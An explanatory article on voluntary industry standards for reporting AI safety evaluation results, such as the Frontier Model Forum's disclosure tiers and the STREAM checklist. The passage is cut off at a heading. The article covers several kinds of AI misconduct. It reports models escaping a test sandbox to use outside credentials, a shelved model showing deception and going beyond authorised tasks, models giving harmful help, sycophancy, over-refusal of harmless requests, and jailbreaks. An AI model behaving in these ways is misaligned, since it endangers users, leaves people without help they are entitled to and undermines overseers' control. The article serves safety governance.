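# Voluntary industry standards for sharing AI safety evaluation results, and how they are reviewed and updated

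## Safety evaluations, model reports and the bodies that write voluntary standards

A voluntary standard for sharing AI safety evaluation results is a published set of practices on what an AI developer should disclose about its safety tests, to whom, and in how much detail. The law does not require developers to follow it. The standards mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies test new models for abilities that could do serious harm, for example guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computer systems. Outsiders want to see the results because otherwise they have only the company's word that a model is safe to release. But a detailed account of what a model can do may also help people who want to use it to cause harm.

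There are three main attempts to deal with this. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, published three reporting tiers in March 2025. STREAM is a checklist for what developers report about their tests. AEF-1 is a standard for outside organisations that test models or check developers' claims.

### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) distinguishes three main methods.

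A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers repeat the test and compare models. For example, Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark contains 1,829 publicly known software flaws, and the score is the share that a model finds again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports scores of 89.6% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and 81.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

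In a red-team exercise, testers act as adversaries and change tactics as the model responds. For example, five people might spend an afternoon trying to get a baking assistant to reveal a recipe it has been told to keep secret. They would end up with a list of tricks that worked, which is useful but hard to compare across models. The FMF considers such exercises a good way to discover risks that developers can then measure more systematically.

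An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task. A researcher might ask 100 beginners to make a sourdough loaf, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and count the edible loaves in each group. The difference between the two counts is the model's contribution. The FMF describes the same design for biology, with participants attempting steps of a laboratory protocol instead of baking bread.

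On the same day in December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published a companion taxonomy for biology, with a list of 18 public documents that reported or mentioned biological safety tests. Twelve used benchmarks and six used controlled studies of people. The Forum warned that some entries might refer to a test without describing it in depth.

The amount of detail in a report matters because similar numbers can rest on very different evidence. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had participants work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. The blogger thezvi quotes the results from Anthropic's report in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without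 it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, whereas an uplift study would test that with a control group.

Some evaluations look at what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off test environment in which most of the tasks could not be solved. Help Net Security reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. However, the new model's output included suspicions of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

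Testers must also decide what state the model should be in. A maximal capability evaluation is meant to find the most a model can do, usually after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and before the developer adds safeguards. A safeguard evaluation tests the model with refusals, filters and other protections in place. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to repeat safeguard evaluations when they change the training data mix or the protections, or give the model a new tool.

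Measuring a model's full ability requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring that ability out. A tester who asks a question once, in one wording, may record a failure where a better prompt would have produced a correct answer. Poor elicitation is dangerous because it makes a model look weaker than it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) warns that small differences in wording can change scores a great deal, and recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task.

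A result means little without a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with a model, by what steps, and where the model would help. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) taxonomy includes, for example, someone who abuses the interface through which the developer sells access, and someone who has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but lacks the computing power or data to retrain it much. Only the first has to get past the developer's filters, so the same test score may be reassuring in one case and worrying in the other. Developers usually work out threat models with specialists in the field and keep revising them, according to the FMF's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

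Scores also need a point of comparison. One is a human baseline, the score that people, usually experts, achieve on the same test. A model that scores 60% on a virology test is well below expert level if virologists average 90%, but well above it if they average 25%. For a similar reason, the FMF asks evaluators to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what anyone could already find through a web search.

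### From the test to the model report

At first, only the developer's testing staff and any outside specialists they bring in see the full record of prompts, answers and scores. They compare the results with the developer's safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities require stronger protection or holding a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that also tests models, describes OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework. When a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model. At "Critical", it also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The results therefore also have to reach the people in the company who decide on safeguards and release.

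Some outside organisations test models before the public gets access. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. What such testers may examine and publish depends largely on their terms with the developer.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through this process in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and released the model.

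The public could read this in the model report, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing. Developers usually call it a model card or system card, and they can change it after release. For example, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the Astra system card on 22 September saying that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and put new results in an appendix. A week later, it added another appendix about a new agent product.

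Later that month, OpenAI made the opposite decision because of test results and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Companies normally publish a model report when they release a model, so when a company holds one back, the public depends on whatever the company chooses to announce.

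Even for a released model, the public report contains less than the internal record, partly because of two kinds of risk. An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information helps someone cause harm. A report would create this risk if it listed the exact laboratory errors a model had corrected. An attention hazard is a risk that publicity draws malicious actors to a possibility they had overlooked. A headline announcing that a model is unusually good at a dangerous task could do this without any technical detail.

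The same worry applies to the test questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes two biological benchmarks that a fund managed by the Forum helped pay for. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. The other benchmark, about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, still needed an information hazard review before publication.

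### Reporting standards, testing standards and safety frameworks

A safety framework is a policy a company sets for itself. METR counted twelve companies with one in December 2025. Nine of the frameworks defined capability thresholds, seven addressed elicitation, and all twelve provided for later updates. Frameworks began as voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

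A standard for running tests applies across companies and covers the quality of the evidence, such as whether testers tried enough prompts or consulted experts in the field. Most of the FMF's 2024 best practices are of this kind. A standard for reporting results covers what developers disclose afterwards, such as how many questions a benchmark had, who set the human baseline, and which details the developer withheld. STREAM and the FMF's reporting tiers are examples. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which outside assessors work.

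A company can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. It might run a careful uplift study but publish only one sentence about it, or describe a weak benchmark in full. Thorough reporting also cannot make up for a vague framework. For example, the biology numbers for Mythos 5.2 rose and Anthropic judged that they had not crossed the next threshold, but thezvi complains that readers could not tell what number would have crossed it.

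### Who writes the standards

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry's own body, lists six members on its *Membership* page: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publish its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, have a safety review process that can delay or suspend a release, and help fund the FMF for at least three years.

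The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is small, with revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, and its six board members are executives of the six member firms. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026. To develop its early best practices, the FMF interviewed the member firms' safety experts and held workshops with them. These experts know how testing works inside the companies, which few outsiders do, but they also work for the firms whose disclosures the guidance covers.

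Researchers and assessors also write standards. A group of researchers wrote STREAM, and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party organisations that test models, wrote AEF-1.

Government institutes issue guidance that developers do not have to follow. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on managing the misuse of AI models and an outline for a testing standard. The FMF commented on both, in September 2024 and September 2025. Government expectations are not always public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August 2026 on a White House meeting with the large AI companies about frontier models, and said that smaller AI labs were unhappy that the rulebook was not public.

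More standards may come from the companies themselves. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it provides for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Separately, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, those three companies hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

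### Origins, 2019 to 2024

Model reports predate the current concern with catastrophic risk. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. The newsletter article *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* (2025) compares the original idea to a nutrition label that lists a model's architecture, training data and known limitations. Leading developers now omit much of that information, which the article attributes to competition, and their reports mostly cover safety testing.

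The promise to publish safety results dates from July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have internal and external testers red-team their models, to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, and to publish a report with each significant new model. The reports were to include safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as they could be disclosed responsibly, but the commitments did not specify how far that was.

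The companies had also promised to create or join a forum for shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), lists its tasks as identifying best practices, advancing safety research, and setting up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. They also planned a public library of evaluations and benchmarks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

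That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. The text went further on disclosure than the White House text. Companies were to tell the public how they carried out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were still to share the more detailed information with trusted actors, such as their home governments.

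In its early best practices of July 2024, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argued that openness about data, methods and analysis lets independent experts reproduce an evaluation and judge what it implies. It also warned that disclosure can create information hazards and make tests less reliable. Developers with bad intentions can game a test if they know its design, and published questions can leak into the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. The FMF suggested publishing some of the prompts or data and keeping the rest hidden. It did not specify who, if anyone, should see the hidden part, but it addressed that question for biological tests in the reporting tiers of March 2025.

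## The Frontier Model Forum's approach: three levels of disclosure and confidential exchange

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, dated 18 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) advises developers on what to tell the public about biological tests, what to show only to trusted outsiders, and what to keep among the people who have to act on it. The advice drew on regular meetings that, according to its annual report, the FMF held with biosafety experts from inside and outside its member firms.

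Ten days later the FMF announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share certain sensitive findings with one another confidentially. Any developer can follow the advice in the brief, but the agreement covers only the companies that signed it.

### The precautionary rule and the public tier

The tiers follow a precautionary rule. A developer should share information more widely only if there is high confidence that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. If a testing team cannot agree on whether a paragraph is safe to publish, the team should keep it within the narrower group.

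The FMF acknowledges that secrecy gives readers less reason to trust a result. The brief therefore divides the information about an evaluation into 18 categories, with eleven for the public, four for trusted networks and three for private disclosure.

Tier 1, the public tier, begins with the research question, so that other researchers know what the test was for. The developer should word the question without revealing a hazardous threat model. The report should also name the scientific domain, because readers need it to interpret the results. It may mention a sub-domain, such as virology or epidemiology, but the developer can omit this if the results make it sensitive.

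The next category is a high-level description of the evaluation methods. The developer should say whether the test was a benchmark, a red-team exercise or a controlled trial, and roughly what it covered. A report on a benchmark should include one example question, with any hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, blacked out. If the benchmark is already public, the developer should publish the full methods and results, which are two further categories in the tier. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that this will allow outside experts to assess the findings and give the public more reason to trust them.

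For tests that involve people, the report should describe the participants, including their expertise in biology and their experience with the model. Without this, readers cannot judge how far the result applies to other people. A study of people with doctorates in microbiology, for example, is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

The report should normally name the models tested, so that others can put the result in context or repeat the work. But it should not draw undue attention to a model that is both good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. The FMF would name a model if the results could not be used to raise biological risks significantly, or if the model is already publicly available. It accepts that naming a public model may add to the hazard, but argues that doing so gives outside security experts a chance to help. Later in the brief, however, the FMF tells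 developers not to publish which model has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. These instructions conflict when a public model has such a vulnerability, and the FMF does not explain which takes precedence.

Example tasks make an evaluation more concrete and help other evaluators design good tests. Developers should publish harmless ones, labelled as low-risk, and keep hazardous ones for the narrower tiers. They should also explain how they calculated their scores, in enough detail for critics to assess the result. Any part of that analysis that describes capabilities useful for misuse should go only to trusted networks. If the analysis reveals an exploitable vulnerability, the developer should fix it before publishing.

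Key findings should also be public, even when they come from private questions. These include the model's accuracy and an overall risk level, such as medium or high, before and after the developer adds safeguards. The report should give the human baseline, which readers need for comparison and which is unlikely to add risk. It should also include the study's limitations, such as a small sample or doubts about whether the results generalise. A benchmark report should state whether its results are based on a single question or a series.

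### Trusted networks and private disclosure

Tier 2 is for what the FMF calls trusted networks: relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. The brief does not explain how a researcher becomes trusted or who decides.

Fully specified threat models go in the tier for trusted networks because experts need them for technical discussion, while a wider audience might use them as a plan for causing harm. If the possible harm is very large, even trusted networks should see little. In-depth methods also belong in this tier, especially new or experimental ones, because they may involve hazardous datasets or a benchmark the developer owns. The Frontier Model Forum puts the detailed methods of uplift studies in this tier or the private one. The public would still learn that the study took place, who took part and how they performed.

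Trusted networks should also receive the detailed interpretation of results. Biological evaluations often use proxies, which are safer tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, so someone has to judge what a good score on the proxy implies about real harm. Expert feedback can improve that judgement, but publishing the full interpretation could show malicious actors which parts of a harmful project a model is good at.

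The remaining category, model enhancements, covers elicitation methods such as further training or scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). Other evaluators need these details to reproduce a result, but someone could also use them to improve a model's performance for harmful purposes. Many experts wanted this category to be public, but the FMF did not find enough consensus. It suggests that developers might publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools.

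Tier 3 is for information too risky to share even with trusted networks. It goes to those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. Specific vulnerabilities belong in this tier because a reader who knows both the model and the method could use them directly. Those who may need to know about them to make a decision include the developer, the company deploying the model, the evaluator and national security bodies.

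They may share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it or after a set period, such as the FMF's example of 12 months. Read literally, this could allow wider sharing while the vulnerability can still be exploited. But the FMF also tells developers not to publish such findings before a fix, so in that case "more widely" may mean only trusted networks. A warning that leaves out the specific model or method can go to trusted networks without waiting for a patch or the end of the set period.

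The training data that improved a model's score on a biology benchmark should also stay private because of misuse risks, attention hazards and commercial confidentiality. A developer may still announce that it excluded certain data, such as virology data. Private test datasets go only to developers, evaluators or national security bodies that need them for a decision. In a footnote, the FMF allows some wider sharing among evaluators. The Virology Capabilities Test is available on broadly similar terms.

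### When the result decides the tier

Eight of the 18 categories carry an asterisk, which means the right tier may depend on what the evaluation finds. Four are in the public tier (models tested, task examples, analysis methodology and key findings), three are in the trusted tier (threat models, detailed interpretation and model enhancements), and one is in the private tier (specific vulnerabilities). A developer therefore cannot finish sorting its report, or promise exactly what it will publish, until it has the results.

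If a model crosses a capability threshold, the Frontier Model Forum says that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something general, such as the overall risk level. Outsiders then mainly want to know whether the safeguards are good enough, but much of the evidence, including known ways around the safeguards, is in Tier 3.

In the opposite case, a developer claims that a model lacks a certain dangerous capability. The developer might use this "inability claim" in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Some experts argue that inability claims call for more openness in every category, because a detailed report gives malicious actors less to work with if the model really lacks the capability, and because outsiders should be able to check a claim that the developer relies on.

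This argument is weaker if the model failed only because the testers did not elicit its full ability, since the developer would then be publishing details about a model whose danger it had underestimated. But outsiders could hardly discover the mistake without seeing how the testers prompted the model, so secrecy would leave it uncorrected.

### An example: a laboratory troubleshooting test

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 120 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Each question describes a routine experiment that went wrong, such as a gel that came out blank, and asks for the likely cause. The developer wrote the questions and has never published them. Twelve working biologists averaged 66 correct answers (55%), and the developer's safety framework sets its threshold at that score. The model answers 48 correctly (40%).

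The table shows one reasonable way to sort the report, and how the sorting could change if the model had got 84 right (70%).

| Part of the report | Score of 40%, below the threshold | Score of 70%, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Research question: can the model diagnose failed experiments as well as a biologist? | Public | Public |
| Domain | Public, including "molecular biology" | Public, perhaps only "biology" |
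| Type of test and one redacted question | Public | Public |
| Training and experience of the 12 biologists | Public | Public, perhaps in less detail |
| Name of the model | Public | Public if the model is already available; otherwise possibly withheld |
| Further sample questions | Public if harmless | Fewer public; more for trusted networks |
| Scoring method | Public | General method public; breakdown by skill for trusted networks |
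| Scores of the model and the biologists | Public | Overall risk level public; exact scores possibly for trusted networks |
| Limitations of the test | Public | Public |
| Full threat model | Trusted networks | Mostly private if the possible harm is very large |
| Full test design | Trusted networks | Trusted networks |
| Interpretation of each group of questions | Trusted networks, with a public summary | Trusted networks or private |
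| Elicitation: 200 hours of work, with a search tool | Hours and general approach public; exact prompts for trusted networks | Hours public; exact prompts for trusted networks or private |
| A wording that gets past the model's refusals | Private | Private |
| Training data that raised the score | Private | Private |
| The 120 questions and their answers | Private | Private |

If the model scores 40%, a reader can see that it fell 18 questions short of the biologists, and can ask whether 12 biologists are enough for a baseline and whether 200 hours of elicitation would have been enough to bring the model up to their level if it was capable of reaching it. Experts who want more openness about claims that a model lacks a capability would also publish the prompts. If the model scores 70%, the reader might learn only that the developer ran a biology benchmark and rated the risk as high.

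None of these steps is compulsory. The developer could publish the 70% score and still follow the brief if it judged the number harmless. Withholding the model's name would make little sense in a report about that model. It matters more in research papers that compare models from several companies.

### The members' agreement to share findings

Developers who follow the tiers still need a way to get sensitive findings to the right people, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) set one up for its members. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers on what they could exchange and what legal protection they would need. It had also tried out briefings on work that members were publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should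 prevent) and OpenAI published reports on threats from malicious users, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other firms.

The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and members can exchange information about who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking, autonomous action, or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

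The agreement covers more subjects than the reporting tiers, including some that are not evaluation results, such as signs that a particular group is attacking a company's systems. Information shared under it reaches a much smaller audience. The agreement and the tiers overlap when a test reveals a dangerous capability or a flaw in the safeguards.

Suppose a tester finds that a model will reveal a secret cake recipe if asked to speak as a character in a play. If the same trick could also get hazardous information out of the model, then under the reporting tiers only those who need the details to make a decision would receive them. That might include another developer whose model has the same weakness, and the agreement gives the tester's employer a secure way to tell that developer.

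More detail appeared in May 2026, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Members may use what they receive for nine purposes:

- detecting threats, including identifying attackers and their methods;
- developing models more safely, for example by generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap;
- preparing for safety and security incidents;
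- designing safety evaluations, including benchmarks and red-team exercises;
- strengthening safeguards against known attacks;
- safety research;
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures;
- monitoring for abnormal behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse;
- finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

The FMF restricts these uses to safety and security. If one company reveals that its model is unexpectedly good at chemistry, a competitor may use that knowledge to write a better test or filter, but not to build a better chemistry product. Safety and commercial uses can overlap, since a model that resists attacks is also easier to sell.

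These restrictions matter because the members are competitors. A company will not describe a weakness if it expects a rival to copy the underlying technique or mention the flaw to customers. Antitrust law is also a concern because it limits what competitors may agree on and can treat exchanges of commercially sensitive information as collusion. The Frontier Model Forum says it built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law. It does not describe how these systems work or whether anyone checks what a company does with a rival's findings.

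In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the FMF to share information about adversarial distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's answers to train another. This can copy the first model's abilities without its safeguards. People familiar with the matter said the companies were sharing only limited information because they were still unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

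Distillation is a security problem, but it also costs the companies money because competitors can sell cheaper imitations. This gives them a strong reason to cooperate that they may not have for other findings. Their sharing of information about distillation is therefore only weak evidence that they would share a biological test result that embarrassed one of them.

### What the members have exchanged

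In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gave the first account of the agreement's results. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a disease spreads might come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack, so a developer has to decide how much the model should answer.

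The FMF planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also wanted to set up more channels with governments and others, and to distribute tools that were too sensitive to publish. In May it was still working on expansion. It described the first year's results as promising and said the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms.

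The public cannot check this, because neither update gives the number of findings exchanged, names a company that changed a safeguard, or describes a problem that the exchange solved. Confidentiality is a good reason to leave out the details of a jailbreak, but a weaker reason to leave out the number of jailbreaks shared and fixed or the average time a fix took, since those figures would help an attacker very little.

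The channel has also done little so far for people outside the industry. In June 2026, the FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he argued that the hacking abilities of the latest models fit a trend that had been visible for years and should not have been a surprise, but he said policymakers' awareness of that trend had been relatively low. By then, FMF members had been able to exchange information about such capabilities for more than a year.

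Meserole proposed strengthening existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster. Many frontier developers already share information voluntarily with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted the channels to focus on information that recipients can act on, so that important warnings do not get lost among technical details.

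The members' cooperation has also recently produced a public method for rating how serious a jailbreak is, presented in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors consider how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026. The FMF is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they do, a company could tell the public how serious a jailbreak was without describing how to perform it.

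### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open kind of exchange. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. The tests mostly measured tendencies, such as whether a model would help a user cause harm, rather than dangerous knowledge of biology. Both companies used models already available to outside software developers, and each relaxed some of its external filters so they would not interfere with the tests.

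*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. In the largest test, a version of Claude acted as an auditor, holding long conversations with each model in made-up situations. Another Claude model then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

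Overall, o3 and o4-mini did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when their instructions encouraged compliance. They gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including planning attacks, usually after just a direct request. All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users too readily. But o3 was more likely to refuse harmless requests. It received high scores for unnecessary refusals in about 4% of the transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

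OpenAI (2025) reported that the two Claude models did very well on tests of whether a model follows its original instructions when a user tries to override them, but less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to test whether models make up facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many false statements but made them less useful.

Neither company offered the results as an exact ranking. Anthropic could not see the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and its tools did not work with OpenAI's flagship o3-pro. OpenAI reused some attack prompts that its red-teamers had developed against its own models, which may have been easier for Claude to resist than attacks tailored to Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes.

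Despite these problems, readers learned much more than they have from the FMF's confidential channel. They could see which models had which weaknesses, read examples and judge the methods. They also had accounts from two companies, each with a commercial reason to notice the other's faults. Anthropic reported that one of its competitor's models often behaved better than its own.

The arrangement still depended on the companies' goodwill. They chose the tests, and they exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of misunderstandings. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which neither report covered in detail. The exchange was a pilot, and neither company committed to a regular schedule.

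Biological test results would also be harder to publish this way, because a transcript in which a model corrects someone's work on a pathogen could itself be hazardous. By contrast, readers can learn that GPT-4.1 is too compliant without learning how to do anything dangerous. Two companies could still test each other's models for biological capabilities and publish only the risk levels, while sending the details to a government institute. That would fit the reporting tiers and give the public a second opinion.

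### The case for controlled disclosure

The strongest reason for caution is that nobody can take back a published detail. A developer that withholds a test method can still publish it if experts later decide it is harmless, but if they find a danger after publication, other people already have copies. Under the precautionary rule, developers keep some harmless details secret to avoid publishing dangerous ones.

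The public can also benefit from some findings without knowing the details. Suppose one company discovers a new way to get past its filters. Publishing the method would let attackers start using it right away, so it makes sense to share it privately with competitors first. They can check their own models and start on a fix that same day, and the public can get a general account later.

The FMF's May 2026 brief adds a legal argument and distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments exchange findings before anything has gone wrong. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

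The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing depends on trust, and that companies will share less if they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. If taking part in a forum can trigger a legal duty to report, a sensible company will limit what it tells the forum. It may first withhold early warnings that are useful but not yet serious enough for a formal report.

Suppose a model tries to open a file outside its test environment and a filter stops it. No one is harmed, and the engineers do not yet know why it happened. They might want to ask colleagues at other companies whether they have seen the same thing. But if that question could count as notice of an incident and start a legal deadline, the company's lawyers might tell them to wait. The other companies would then learn of the problem later, perhaps from an incident of their own.

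The FMF also warns that broad reporting rules can bury serious cases under minor ones, and that short deadlines can force companies to report before they understand the cause. In his testimony, Meserole said that companies that voluntarily give sensitive information to a government agency need to know when the agency might have to disclose it to the public.

This is a plausible account of how companies behave, but the FMF supports it with general lessons from other industries and offers no evidence that an AI company has held back a finding for this reason. The FMF's members would also be subject to any new duties. The argument does not rule out mandatory reporting, since a government could require reports of serious incidents while protecting what companies tell one another about near misses. The FMF itself describes information sharing and incident reporting as complementary.

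### Gaps in the approach

The tiers apply only to biology. By July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published several briefs on cybersecurity and AI agents, but no reporting tiers for either. A developer with a worrying result in another field can borrow the biological categories, but they do not always fit. A software company can often repair a flaw that a model has found, which makes the details much less dangerous, while a biological method may remain hazardous for years. The right delay before publication could therefore be very different.

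The FMF also presents the tiers as preliminary. It describes them as an emerging consensus, records disagreements in the footnotes, and promises regular review. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but it leaves developers so much discretion that two companies could report the same result quite differently and both claim to have followed the advice.

No mechanism exists for checking such a claim. Companies do not sign up to the tiers, and the membership criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's annual report do not mention them. The developer decides which tier each piece of information belongs in. It does not have to list what it withheld or explain whether it did so for safety or commercial reasons. It can therefore use the same rule to leave embarrassing results out of a report as it uses for dangerous ones.

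The brief also does not ask for attestation, in which an independent party confirms that it has seen the withheld details and states its conclusions. If a model report leaves out the threat model, the public cannot tell whether government experts have examined it or the company never shared it.

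## The public reporting approach: checklists for what a model report should contain

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are based on the harm that publishing a detail could do, while the public reporting approach is based on what readers need to know. Its supporters argue that outsiders can judge a safety claim only if the report shows how the developer ran the test. For example, a score of 40% on a set of biology questions is reassuring if the model knows little biology, but not if its safeguards made it refuse half of the questions or the testers tried only one prompt.

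The most detailed version of this approach is STREAM, a checklist that eight researchers published in August 2025. Government institutes have since written broader guidance, and a coalition of researchers has built a common format for displaying results.

### Why readers need the method

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers write model reports in the style of scientific papers but often omit the details that let scientists check one another's work. Some reports claim that a model beats the average human without saying which humans. Others alter a published benchmark. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a laboratory benchmark, into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but a reader who compares o3's score with scores on the original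 version will draw the wrong conclusion unless the report explains the change.

When reports leave out details, governments and other outsiders can be too cautious or not cautious enough. Good reports also give them time to prepare, for example by tightening controls on laboratory supplies before a model reaches a dangerous level. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer usually cannot undo the release.

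McCaslin and colleagues also cite companies that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. These cases are good reasons to distrust a company's unsupported word, but they offer less reason to expect much from a checklist, since a dishonest company can fill one in falsely. A checklist is more useful against carelessness and selective omission. Several teams often contribute to a developer's report under commercial deadlines, and a list of what to include makes it harder to forget something.

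### How STREAM came about

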